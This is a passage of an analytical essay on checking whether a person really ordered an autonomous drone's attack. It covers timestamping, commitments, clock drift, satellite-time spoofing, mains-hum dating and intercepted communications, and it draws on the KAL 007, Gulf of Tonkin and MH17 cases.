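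The prompt also takes up time and attention when the operator should be looking at the target. It may work better during the rest of the shift. If prompts arrive at random, on average every ten minutes, a console left unattended for half an hour has only about a 5 percent chance (*e*⁻³) of receiving none. The missing answers would show that nobody was there. This would catch a unit that left its consoles unattended and had no forgery software ready, but not a state that had prepared such software or kept a soldier at the console to answer prompts while the drones chose their own targets.

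### The operator as a witness

A biometric match at least gives the examiner a name to investigate. Suppose the record lists Sergeant Weber as having ordered the attack at 14:03:08.0. The examiner can ask for the duty roster, the building's door log, and the sergeant's leave and medical records. If Weber paid for lunch in a town 40 kilometers away at 14:01, the match is false, however good the sensor was.

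The army also keeps many of these records and could change them, but a forger has to know which ones exist. A contractor may keep the door log, a bank the payment record, and a telephone company the phone's location. Weber's colleagues know who sat next to them. A program that picks an operator's name in a fraction of a second can check the roster, but the roster won't show that Weber swapped shifts that morning without telling anyone.

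The examiner can also interview Weber, preferably before showing Weber the record. It is best to ask about things that a briefing might leave out, such as what the vehicle did before the attack, who else was in the room and what happened on the next flight. Interviewing the colleagues separately would make it harder for everyone to learn the same story. If Weber recalled a detail that also appears in sealed film from another camera, that would be good evidence that Weber was watching.

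An operator's failure to remember an attack is weak evidence that the record was forged. The examiner may arrive a year later, and someone who has ordered 300 attacks may not remember this one. The named operator may also have left the army or died. A state that forges a record might prefer to name someone it can trust to lie, or someone who can no longer answer. Because armies are reluctant to name their operators, the record could identify them by code, and the state could reveal a name only when an attack is under examination. The state would have to commit to the list of codes and names in advance, since it could otherwise choose whichever name suited it after reading the accusation.

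If the treaty organization registered the fingerprints and the reader resisted injected data, the state could name only a person whose living finger was on the reader. An officer who needed Weber's finger at 14:03:20 would have to ask Weber for it. Weber would see the vehicle already burning on the screen and know that the order came after the shot.

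## Establishing when the command was given

An order that Weber signs at 14:03:20 can carry the time 14:03:08.0. To expose the false time, an examiner has to establish when the command was created, without relying on a clock that the state can set.

### The earliest and the latest possible time

To explain time-stamping, Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, uses the example of film kidnappers who prove a hostage is alive by photographing the hostage with that day's newspaper. The photograph can't be older than the newspaper, because nobody could have known the headlines in advance. It can be newer, because the kidnappers could keep the newspaper and take the picture a month later. But if the family received the picture on Tuesday, the kidnappers took it no later than Tuesday.

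An examiner needs the same two proofs for a command. The first is a number in the command that nobody could have known before 14:03:06, which shows that the command was signed no earlier than that. This exposes a post-dated command, because an officer who signs at 13:00 doesn't have the number yet. The second is a hash of the command that reached the treaty organization by 14:03:10, which shows that the command was signed no later than that. This exposes a backdated command, because Weber didn't sign until ten seconds later.

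Neither proof can replace the other. Weber can still put the old number into a new command at 14:03:20, and a deposited hash doesn't prevent post-dating. In *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues give the example of a bank that forbids post-dated checks. A customer signs a check with next month's date, uses it at once as security for a loan from another bank, and enters it in a public ledger only when the date arrives. The ledger doesn't show that the check is a month old. An army could likewise sign an order at 13:00, date it 14:03, and deposit its hash at 14:03.

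The weapon's challenge value can establish the earliest time the command could have been given if inspectors trust the box that generates it. A public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule, would let anyone check that time. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the one run by NIST, the American standards agency. It releases 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a signature, the time and the hash of the previous release, so that even NIST can't change an old number without detection. In the invented engagement, a command containing the number from 14:03:00 could have been given at most eight seconds before the recorded time.

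However, the chain of hashes doesn't stop the agency from giving someone a number before publication. An examiner investigating the United States would have to consider whether the military had received the agency's numbers early. The agency can mix in public values from outside to show that it didn't calculate its numbers before a certain time. A beacon that no single government runs seems better. drand (2023), a network of independent organizations, releases a new value every three seconds. Each value requires contributions from several members, so none of them can predict it alone.

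Scientists used to rely on paper notebooks to establish the latest time an entry could have been made. Haber and Stornetta (1991), the paper that introduced cryptographic time-stamping, takes as its model a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, in which a late insertion would leave traces. The digital version is a server that returns a signed certificate for each hash it receives, containing the time, a running number and the hash of the previous certificate. If the treaty organization ran such a server and regularly published its latest certificate, it couldn't insert a backdated certificate to help an ally.

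How much time a forger has depends on when the hash leaves the state. Altmann doesn't specify how often the organization would fetch hashes between inspections. For the shot at 14:03:09.0, three possible schedules would work out as follows:

| Hashes leave the state | Next departure | Time left after the shot | Forgery that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 15:00:00 | 56 minutes 51 seconds | An officer learns who was in the vehicle and persuades an operator to sign |
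| Every minute | 14:04:00 | 51 seconds | An operator signs at 14:03:20 |
| Every ten seconds | 14:03:10 | 1 second | Only software that the state prepared in advance |

A hash takes up 32 bytes, so a console that sent one every ten seconds would add only about 276 kilobytes of network traffic a day. A fixed schedule would also protect military secrets better than sending a message after each attack, because an outsider who counted the messages couldn't tell when the army was fighting.

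### Whether the command came before the shot

A beacon value from 14:03:06 and a deposit at 14:03:10 place the command within a four-second window, but the weapon also fired in that window. A program that inserted a command at 14:03:09.2, just after the drone had fired on its own, would meet both limits.

Gubrud and Altmann's rule that the console's time must precede the weapon's time is meant to catch this, but whether it does depends on how the console's glass box gets the time. If the box reads its own clock as the command passes through, it will record 14:03:09.2, and the rule will expose the forgery. If the box accepts a time from the console's software, the program can supply 14:03:08.0, and the forgery will pass the check.

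The message from the console to the weapon doesn't help here, because Gubrud and Altmann have the console send it "immediately following the engagement". The program inserts its command at 14:03:09.2, the console's box calculates the hash, and the message arrives at the weapon 0.6 seconds later, at 14:03:09.8. The weapon's box now holds a hash and an earlier console time, as it would if a person had given the command. Altmann describes this as proof that a link existed at the time of the engagement, but a working link after the shot doesn't show that a command came before it. Proving even the link requires the weapon's box to record when the message arrived, which neither paper mentions. Without an arrival time, the message might have got through twenty minutes later, when the jamming stopped.

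The scheme would be much stronger if the console's box sent a hash of the command before the shot. This hash, called a commitment, would fix the command's content without revealing it, and the box could attach it to the command itself. In the invented engagement, the commitment would leave at 14:03:08.0 and reach the weapon's box at 14:03:08.6. The weapon's box would store it and then register the shot at 14:03:09.0. Because that box would record both events on its own clock, their order would not depend on whether the console's and weapon's clocks agree.

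The commitment would cover the command and what the operator had seen up to then. Another hash would cover the rest of the record afterwards, since the camera is still filming when the command is given. The commitment adds 32 bytes to a message that the console has to send anyway, so the delay is negligible. A treaty could also require the weapon's box to block the firing circuit until a commitment arrives. Armies would dislike having an inspected device in the firing circuit, and a box that only records that a shot had no commitment before it is nearly as useful to an examiner.

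With this change, both Weber's signature at 14:03:20 and the program's command at 14:03:09.2 come too late. The state can still forge a command if the drone holds fire until the forgery program on the console returns one. The events are then in the correct order, although no person took part.

But this forgery removes two of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon. The drone loses its advantage in speed, because the image and the command each take 0.6 seconds to cross the link and the program has to wait another two seconds or so to imitate a person, which adds up to about 3.2 seconds. The drone also can't attack when the enemy jams the link. A state that wanted autonomous weapons only because it was short of operators would still benefit.

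### How fast two clocks drift apart

If a treaty kept the original rule, the examiner would have to compare clocks on two machines. Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and engineers give their error in parts per million. A clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day (86,400 seconds × 0.00002).

If the console's clock loses time at this rate and the weapon's clock gains it, they separate by 40 parts per million, or one second in 25,000 seconds. That is about 6.9 hours, well within the flight time of a large drone. By then the console's clock is half a second slow and the weapon's is half a second fast. Suppose the weapon fires at 14:03:09.0 and the operator presses the button at 14:03:09.9. The console records the command at 14:03:09.4 and the weapon records the shot at 14:03:09.5, so the rule accepts the command as having come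 first. If the clocks drift the other way, a command given at 14:03:08.0, one second before the shot, is recorded at 14:03:08.5, and so is the shot. With a little more drift, properly commanded attacks begin to look like violations.

Better clocks make this much less likely. The crystal figures below come from *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025). The last column assumes that two clocks of the same type drift in opposite directions.

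| Clock | Error in parts per million | Drift per day | Time until two clocks differ by one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain crystal, upper end | 50 | 4.3 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Plain crystal, lower end | 10 | 0.9 seconds | 14 hours |
| Crystal with temperature correction | 1 | 0.09 seconds | 6 days |
| Crystal in a small oven | 0.1 | 0.009 seconds | 58 days |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | About 0.001 at first | About 0.0001 seconds at first | About 20 months |

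The atomic clock takes up less than 17 cubic centimeters. According to its maker, Microchip, its rate typically changes by less than 0.9 parts per billion a month as it ages, and by at most 0.3 parts per billion between −40 and 80 degrees Celsius. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, reports an initial error of up to 0.5 parts per billion for a low-noise model. The table's figure of 20 months applies if all three errors add together.

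Temperature and age also affect the crystals. Ardizzon and colleagues studied the clocks in tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, because workshops might reset these clocks only once every two years. They calculated that worst-case errors after two years ranged from 71 to 426 seconds across 15 temperature-corrected models, ten of which could be wrong by up to 110 seconds. Conditions are harder for a drone's clock than for a console's, since a drone can go from a hot runway into very cold air within minutes.

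An examiner can correct for some of the drift. If the weapon's clock was right at takeoff and 0.3 seconds slow at landing ten hours later, it was probably about 0.15 seconds slow halfway through the flight. This is only an estimate, because the clock may have lost most of the 0.3 seconds while it was cold. The state could blame drift for a one-second contradiction in its records if the clocks used plain crystals, but not if they were oven-controlled or atomic clocks that inspectors had set a week earlier.

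### Satellite time and its falsification

Clock drift matters less than the state's ability to set its clocks to any time it likes. Navigation satellites seem like an obvious remedy because they carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A cheap receiver can use their signals to correct its own clock to well within a thousandth of a second.

The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out and send false ones, which is called spoofing. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, describes how spoofing spread through civil aviation. It affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Between 15 July and 15 August, 41,000 flights received false signals. Almost all the transmitters were military equipment near war zones, used mainly to confuse drones,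 so the airliners were probably not the targets.

GPS spoofing is better known for giving aircraft false positions, but it has also given some the wrong time. The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024) describes a case in which false signals suddenly set an airliner's clocks forward by years. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver can seem to recover when it leaves the affected area but still give false information hours later. An enemy could therefore put a wrong time into an honest army's records, so a wrong time isn't proof of forgery.

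The state under examination may also own such transmitters, and it can put one beside its own console. Pen Test Partners, a security company, notes that many receivers won't accept a time earlier than their current one but will accept a jump forward. This would make it harder to turn back the console's clock, but a forger could push the weapon's clock forward instead. If the weapon's clock runs 15 seconds fast, it stamps a shot fired at 14:03:09 as 14:03:24. Weber's order, which the console correctly recorded at 14:03:20, then seems to come before the shot. Someone outside the state who had timed the shot could expose the error.

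Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a defense against false signals. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* calls it the first such protection for civilian users worldwide. Each satellite broadcasts its data with a short code that depends on a secret key, and the system publishes the key a little later so that receivers can check the code. Once the key is public, anyone can make a valid code for false data, so the receiver has to know that the data arrived before then. According to *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024), the receiver must usually know the time to within 30 seconds.

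A receiver needs a trustworthy clock before it can trust the time from the satellites. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) requires this clock to get its time through two-way contact with a server, never from the satellites. Its proofs assume that the attacker can't tamper with the clock. This is reasonable for a car whose owner wants the right time, but a console's owner may have a reason to set the clock wrong.

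A state can falsify a console's clock without forging the signal. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, prove that an attacker can defeat every one-way time signal by delaying it, because a delayed copy of a genuine signal has the same cryptographic marks as the original. An army could therefore record Galileo's signals and play them to its own console 12 seconds late. The console's clock would then be 12 seconds behind, well within the 30-second limit, and would stamp Weber's order of 14:03:20 as 14:03:08. A further Galileo service was still completing its qualification, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. It will authenticate the signal that receivers use to measure distance, but by Narula and Humphreys' argument, it can't rule out delay either.

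### A clock from the treaty organization

The treaty organization could put its own clock into each glass box and set it during inspections. An atomic clock would be within about 0.05 seconds of the right time after six months, even if all its errors added up. But it uses almost 120 milliwatts, or about 520 watt-hours in half a year, which is roughly nine laptop batteries. A temperature-corrected crystal uses about one milliwatt and could run from a small battery, but it might be 16 seconds wrong over the same period. The box could draw power from the console or the drone and use its battery only for interruptions. If the battery also ran out, the box should record that it had lost the time, since the state could otherwise reset the clock by cutting the power.

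Between inspections, the organization could check the box's clock by exchanging messages with the box. For example, the organization's server sends a random number at 12:00:00.0 and, at 12:00:01.2, receives a signed reply with that number and the box's own time, 12:00:00.9. The box must have read its clock between the server sending the number and receiving the reply. If it did so at the start of that interval, the clock was 0.9 seconds fast, and if it did so at the end, the clock was 0.3 seconds slow.

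Most computers assume that a message takes equally long in each direction, which would make this clock 0.3 seconds fast. The state could exploit this assumption by delaying messages in only one direction. For a secure check, Narula and Humphreys require unpredictable messages from both sides, a route with no significantly faster alternative, and a known round-trip time that the side with the reference clock can measure. The state can't make messages travel faster than light, which limits how much it can offset a delay it has added. If the round trip normally takes 0.1 seconds over a cable and suddenly takes 1.2, the organization should treat the result as suspect.

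The examiner can also check the command against the speed of light. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometers above the equator, a signal needs at least 0.24 seconds in each direction, or 0.48 seconds for the round trip. If a drone sends an image and receives a signed command responding to it 0.3 seconds later, the command can't have come over that link. Something closer must have signed it, perhaps a program on the drone with a copy of the console's key.

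In the invented engagement, the image would have left the drone at about 14:03:05.4, and the command arrived at 14:03:08.6. The weapon's box can measure this 3.2-second gap with its own clock, so the result doesn't depend on the console's clock. The satellite link accounts for at least 0.48 seconds of the gap, which leaves the operator at most 2.7 seconds to look at the image and decide. A reply too fast for a person can reveal a machine, but a program can delay its reply, so a slow one isn't evidence of a person.

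### Dating a recording by mains hum

Footage from the console's camera may contain an accidental record of when it was made. Europe's electricity supply alternates 50 times a second, but the exact frequency drifts by a few hundredths of a cycle per second as supply and demand change. Microphones often pick up the alternation as a faint hum, and a camera can pick it up from the flicker of lamps. The pattern of changes over several minutes is practically unique, so an analyst can find out when the recording was made by matching the pattern to a log of the grid's frequency. The Romanian audio expert Catalin Grigoras developed the method for criminal cases, and London's Metropolitan Police began keeping a continuous log in 2005.

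The method appeals to examiners because a state can't stop others from keeping their own log. The frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a computer plugged into a socket in Lisbon records the same pattern as one in Warsaw. A neighboring country could therefore have an independent log of the hum in a military building that its inspectors have never entered.

The method works best on long recordings. In 2009 the Dutch forensic researchers Maarten Huijbregtse and Zeno Geradts showed that recordings shorter than ten minutes can match the wrong part of a log, and proposed a more robust way of comparing them. Even a correct match is unlikely to place a recording more precisely than to within about a second, because analysts commonly estimate the frequency about once a second, from stretches of several seconds. If an hour of console film in today's record came from last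 Tuesday, the method would show the mismatch clearly. But a few seconds of film around the command would not be enough to show whether Weber pressed the button at 14:03:08 or 14:03:20.

Hum can also reveal a cut. Suppose the state removes 12 seconds from the film so that the button press appears earlier. If the grid runs at exactly 50 cycles a second, it completes 600 cycles in that time, and the hum continues smoothly across the cut. At 50.02 cycles a second, it completes 600.24 cycles, and the hum jumps by about a quarter of a cycle at the cut. A forger who knows this can move the cut by a few thousandths of a second so that the hum lines up.

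A forger with more time can filter out the original hum and add an artificial one that matches the log for the claimed time. A program that forges footage live doesn't need to do this, since its footage can include the hum already in the room. Drones aren't connected to the grid, and a console that runs on a field generator has a hum that no log records. Mains hum is therefore most useful against a careless forger who reuses old footage from a permanent base.

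### When the link is down

The console sends hashes to the treaty organization by cable, so the examiner can still establish when it signed a command even if the radio link to the drone is jammed. To establish whether the weapon received the command, the examiner needs the record in the weapon's box. If the commitment arrived at 14:03:08.6 and the link failed at 14:03:08.8, the box still holds evidence of a command before the shot at 14:03:09.0, and inspectors can read it after the drone lands. If the link failed at 14:03:08.3, before the commitment could arrive, the box holds a record of the shot but no commitment, regardless of what the console sent.

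A weapon that destroys itself is a harder case, because if it has no link, it can't send its data to the control station before its box is lost. The examiner would then know that somebody had signed a command, but not whether the command reached the weapon.

The console may also lose its connection to the treaty organization, for example at a forward base under attack. Its box could then use a calculation to show how old a record is. *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions* (Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner) uses calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. A typical step is to square a number, divide by a fixed number and keep the remainder. If the fixed number is 33, a box that starts from the hash 2 gets 4, 16, 25 and 31. Real systems use a large fixed number whose factors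 nobody knows, because knowing them would allow a shortcut. An examiner can check the result quickly without repeating every step.

If the connection returned at 20:03, six hours after the attack, an honest box could present six hours' worth of steps that began with the hash of the record. A state with a computer 10 percent faster could do the same number of steps in about five hours and 27 minutes, which would leave it 33 minutes to invent a record. Landerreche and colleagues assume that an attacker is at most about twice as fast, which would leave the state up to about three hours. The proof therefore gets weaker the longer the interruption lasts, and the inspectors need to know how fast the best available hardware is.

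The paper acknowledges that the method also can't expose a post-dated command, because the state can sign an order early and start the calculation late. A disconnected console doesn't receive new beacon values. If it lost its connection at 13:00, orders signed at 13:01 and 14:03 would both contain the value from 13:00, and only a challenge value from the weapon could tell them apart.

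## Checking the record against intercepted communications

Glass boxes, clocks and chips are all on equipment that the accused state owns. Its radio commands to drones, however, travel through open air, so an enemy or a neighboring country with a receiver in the right place can record them without the state's permission.

### What a listener learns from an encrypted link

Armies usually encrypt their drone links, so a listener can't read the command. The listener can still record when a transmission began and ended, its frequency and strength, and the direction it came from. Two receivers some distance apart give two bearings, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. A one-degree error in a bearing misses a transmitter 50 kilometers away by about 900 meters, which is usually close enough to tell one base from another.

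This makes an engagement record simple to test, because each command in it should match a transmission. In the invented engagement, the command left the console at 14:03:08.0 and reached the weapon at 14:03:08.6, so a listener should have picked up a signal between those times, allowing for clock errors. If the listener heard nothing, or the enemy was jamming that frequency, the state has to explain how the command got through. An army knows when its own jammers were running, so it may have useful evidence even if it wasn't listening.

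Intercepted communications could expose a fabricated record of an attack like the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their communications link and then searched for targets. If that is true, a nearby Russian receiver might have detected the links going silent, and a later record showing a human command for each drone would contradict that evidence.

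The result depends on how the false command got into the record:

| Source of the false command | What a listener would hear |
|---|---|
| Software inserts it or copies an old one after the attack | Nothing at 14:03:08 |
| Software inserts it during the attack and transmits it | A signal at 14:03:08 |
| An operator gives it at 14:03:20 and the console backdates it | Nothing at 14:03:08, perhaps a signal at 14:03:20 |
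| An operator gives it before the mission and the drone stores it | Nothing at 14:03:08 |
| An operator gives it before the mission and the console stores it until the attack | A signal at 14:03:08 |

Comparing the record with intercepted communications works against authorizations forged after the engagement, because the forger can't go back and transmit a matching signal. If a program transmitted the command on time, the record will match even though no person made the decision, since a match shows only that there was traffic on the link.

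A listener who stores the encrypted signal itself can help the examiner more. If the console's glass box also keeps each encrypted packet it sends, the examiner can compare the two copies bit by bit without decrypting them. Even a 256-bit packet has too many possible values to guess, so identical copies would show that the packet was transmitted.

### Signals that a listener misses, and signals that mean nothing

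Many drone links carry constant traffic. The console may send steering corrections or routine status messages several times a second, so a listener would hear a signal at 14:03:08 whatever the operator was doing. Armies can also fill a link with dummy data so that an enemy can't tell when they are busy. This is a sensible precaution, but it also gives cover to an army that falsifies its records. As long as the link works, a forgery program could even send a single dummy packet at the moment it plans to enter in the record, with almost no effort.

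A listener can also miss a genuine command. A one-meter dish transmitting to a satellite at 14 gigahertz produces a beam about 1.5 degrees wide, and a receiver on the ground outside that beam gets only faint leakage. The satellite's signal down to the drone is easier to receive, because a one-degree beam from geostationary orbit covers a circle more than 600 kilometers across. But that signal may also carry many other users' traffic, and it doesn't reveal where the console is.

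Some signals are designed to be hard to detect. A transmitter can spread its power over a band a thousand times wider than the message needs, which makes the signal a thousand times weaker at any one frequency and can hide it in the background noise. The drone has the pattern used to spread the signal, so it can put the signal back together.

When an operator controls a weapon through a cable, there may be no radio signal to intercept. An operator can also sit many kilometers from the antenna, so that a listener locates only the antenna. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fiber and need no radio link, so an absence of intercepted signals is normal even when a pilot controls every movement.

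The curve of the Earth causes a less obvious gap. Over flat ground, a receiver on a 20-meter mast can pick up a drone flying at 100 meters from about 60 kilometers away, but it can pick up a console antenna 10 meters high from only about 31. If the receiver were 45 kilometers from both, it would pick up the drone's video but miss every command sent to the drone. A receiver on an aircraft at 10,000 meters could pick up the same antenna from over 400 kilometers, but only while the aircraft was flying.

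A missing signal counts against a record only if the listener would normally have heard it. The more often the listener misses genuine commands, the less a missing signal counts, and the examiner can estimate that miss rate only from many records.

### Flight 007 and the missing half of a conversation

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, didn't mention a missile when he announced that an unidentified plane without navigation lights had ignored Soviet fighters and continued toward the Sea of Japan.

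Five days later the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played a recording of the Soviet pilots' radio transmissions to the United Nations Security Council. The U.S. State Department (1983) printed excerpts in its monthly bulletin. At 18:18:34 Greenwich time, the attacking pilot reported that the plane's navigation lights were on. At 18:26:20 he said, "I have executed the launch," and two seconds later he reported the target destroyed. The Soviet government admitted that its forces had shot the plane down on the day Kirkpatrick played the recording. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* attributes the admission to the intercepts and other evidence.

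The pilots had spoken without encryption, so the recordings were much better evidence than an encrypted burst. Yet President Reagan acknowledged that the Japanese ground stations had recorded only the pilots, not their ground controllers. He thought the pilot's words made it plain that the pilot was answering orders. That is a reasonable inference, but an examiner checking for a human command would have wanted the controllers' side of the conversation too.

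The first transcript of the pilots' half was also incomplete. Kirkpatrick told the Security Council that the pilot had not mentioned warning shots. On 11 September, the moderator of CBS News' *Face the Nation* (1983) noted that the State Department had released revisions. In the corrected version, the pilot reported firing bursts from his cannon. The Moscow Times' *30 Years After the Cold War Tragedy of Flight 007* also describes cannon fire meant to get the airliner's attention.

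The correction didn't fully support Moscow's account. The Soviet news agency TASS had claimed that the fighter fired tracer shells, which glow in flight. According to James Oberg's website, the pilot told the newspaper Izvestiya in 1991 that he had fired no tracers and later received orders to lie about it. Without tracers, the airliner's crew could easily have missed the shots in the dark.

American officials also read too much into the recording, which was good evidence of the launch but poor evidence of what the pilot believed. Reagan said that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but a civilian airliner. But the *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet" reported, based on released documents, that American intelligence had quickly concluded that the Soviets had not recognized it as one.

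Kirkpatrick assured the Council that nobody had cut the tape, and said the recorder ran only when someone spoke. A voice-activated recorder can't prove silence, because a gap on the tape looks the same whether nobody spoke or the receiver failed. To show that no command crossed a drone link, the listener has to record continuously, including background noise.

### The Gulf of Tonkin and the attack that nobody ordered

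On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts. Pilots overhead saw no boats, and Captain John Herrick, who commanded the mission, soon radioed his doubts. President Lyndon Johnson approved air strikes within three hours after the shooting ended.

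President Johnson's officials relied on intercepts to settle doubts about whether a second attack had happened in the Gulf of Tonkin. In 1968, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara still described the intercepts to senators as "unimpeachable." Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, re-examined the original material in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that there had been no second attack.

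The trouble began when a Marine listening post at Phu Bai took part of an order to three North Vietnamese boats to be about "military operations." The Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long journey, and the message named no target, but the post warned of an attack on the destroyers. Navy listeners in the Philippines translated the same message as an order about refueling, but they sent their version at a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. The boats were salvaging two others that the Americans had damaged on 2 August.

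McNamara's main proof was a message that appeared to be North Vietnam's own report on the battle. In the NSA's translation, the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two ships," but the navy post's translation had "two comrades" instead of "two ships." The NSA had also joined two separate messages into one. The time on the message should also have raised doubts. A North Vietnamese radio operator had logged it for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and it had probably already passed through another station by then. Hanyok thinks somebody wrote the original at or before the first shot, so it can't have been a report on the battle.

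Hanyok's argument from silence is close to the test for an engagement record. During the real attack on 2 August, American listeners picked up orders and position reports throughout the day, even during the fighting. On 4 August they heard no orders to attack and detected no radar from attacking boats. The NSA urgently asked the listeners aboard the *Maddox* for proof, and within five hours they answered that they had none. Hanyok also found no change in North Vietnamese radio procedures that could have hidden such traffic. The silence on 4 August is convincing because the same listeners had heard a real attack two days earlier.

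The NSA's summaries of the incident left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts. Hanyok thinks staff wanted to support the Navy's claim and passed on only what fitted it. He doesn't think anyone manufactured evidence. In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, objected to parts of this account but agreed that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack. Hanyok defended his work in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

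Outsiders could not judge the evidence for themselves until four decades later, when the NSA released nearly 200 documents in 2005 and 2006, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). History News Network cites a New York Times report that senior officials had resisted the release, fearing comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq. An examiner who receives only a listener's summary is in the same position as Johnson's officials, so it is much safer to ask for the original recordings, including those that don't fit the accusation.

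### MH17 and intercepts from a party to the war

On 17 July 2014 a Buk antiaircraft missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Dutch prosecutors charged four men who had fought with pro-Russian separatists. Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022) reported that much of the evidence consisted of phone calls that Ukrainian intelligence had intercepted. Ukraine was at war with the separatists and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

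The judges therefore relied on other evidence as well as the calls. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes how they compared the calls with phone mast data, which showed the suspects' phones moving along the route the callers had discussed. Photographs and videos showed the missile launcher on the same route. A bow-tie-shaped fragment from a crew member's body matched a type of Buk warhead.

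One of the accused, Oleg Pulatov, said that the separatists had staged the calls to mislead the enemy. The court found this totally implausible, since a launcher had driven to the place mentioned in the calls and fired a missile. Other suspects suggested outside the courtroom that someone had tampered with the recordings and images. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace.

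Russia's foreign ministry complained that Ukraine had withheld radar data and air traffic control recordings, and said American satellite images could have provided some clarity, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2022). An examiner would want all of this material, and a state that supplies intercepts but withholds its radar data invites suspicion. But the missing material mattered less here because the other evidence agreed. Russia's own evidence was weak. The court noted that material from Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. The state-owned manufacturer of the Buk argued for a different launch site, but other experts couldn't reproduce its calculations.

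The prosecutors also had some evidence of the kind that an encrypted link would provide, a record of connections without their content. From 15:48 to 16:31 a suspect's phone connected to masts close to the launch site, but the wiretap produced no conversations, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech of the Public Prosecution Service day 2* (2021). A witness photographed the missile's smoke trail at 16:25.

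The court convicted three of the four men but could not establish who had ordered the launch, or why. It could still infer that the launch was deliberate, because a Buk needs a trained crew to complete several steps before firing. An examiner can't reason this way about an autonomous weapon, because the dispute is over whether any person took part.

### Why states keep intercepts secret

If a listener reveals that it can detect a signal designed to escape notice, the army using it will replace it. Publishing only the time and frequency of an intercept gives away less than publishing a translated message, but it still shows what the receiver can pick up and roughly where it was.

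Releasing intercepts can also harm allies. NSA's *Back in Time* (2006), an in-house article that later leaked, says the Soviets learned nothing new about American capabilities from the flight 007 recording. But American and Japanese stations had both intercepted the pilots' communications, and Kirkpatrick used the Japanese tape because it was clearer. This exposed Japan's role and badly damaged the relationship. The Japanese agency then received instructions restricting what it could do in similar cases.

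A state may therefore keep quiet even if its intercepts would expose a forgery, or it may release only the intercepts that help its case. For example, a hostile listener that checked 43 commands and found transmissions for 40 could publicize only the three for which it found none.

### Confirming an intercept without seeing the receiver

The accused state will probably call any damaging intercept a forgery. Anyone could type a log entry recording that there was no signal at 14:03:08, and software can now imitate a pilot's voice. In the MH17 case, the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022) describes a disinformation campaign that began immediately after the disaster and never stopped.

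Hashes can protect a listener's log just as they protect an engagement record. The listener could deposit a hash with the treaty organization every minute, before learning what the accused state's record contains. To save space, the hashes can be combined in pairs, and the results combined in pairs again, until one hash covers the whole day. The listener can later disclose a single minute along with the 11 other hashes needed to link it to the day's hash, without revealing anything about the other 1,439 minutes. Each minute's entry needs a random number mixed in before it is hashed, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its hash.

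Like any sealed record, the entry could still have been false from the start, so the organization could test the listener's abilities without seeing the equipment. It would pick 20 moments from records that the accused state has already handed over, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to pick a moment when the console was transmitting or one when it was silent. The listener would then have to say whether the console was transmitting at each moment. Someone who was only guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. The test is useless for a link that transmits all the time.

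The encrypted packets are stronger evidence. Suppose the listener's recording contains the packets that the console sent at 14:03:05 and 14:03:11, identical to the copies in the state's sealed record, but nothing at 14:03:08. The listener couldn't have invented those packets, so the receiver was working and within range a few seconds before and after the supposed command. The state could still argue that the signal faded for a moment, or that the listener deleted one packet before depositing the hash. A second recording with the same gap, from a country with no stake in the war, would make both explanations less likely.

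Keeping the original recording for longer than anyone expects to need it also helps. In 1958 the Soviets denied responsibility for shooting down an American reconnaissance plane over Armenia, and United Nations ambassadors received copies of intercepted Soviet communications. Almost 50 years later, according to an in-house NSA article (2006), staff found the tapes again and a linguist checked the old transcript against them. If the original Vietnamese text from Tonkin had not been lost, historians could have settled whether the message was about ships or comrades.

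### Wreckage and tracks

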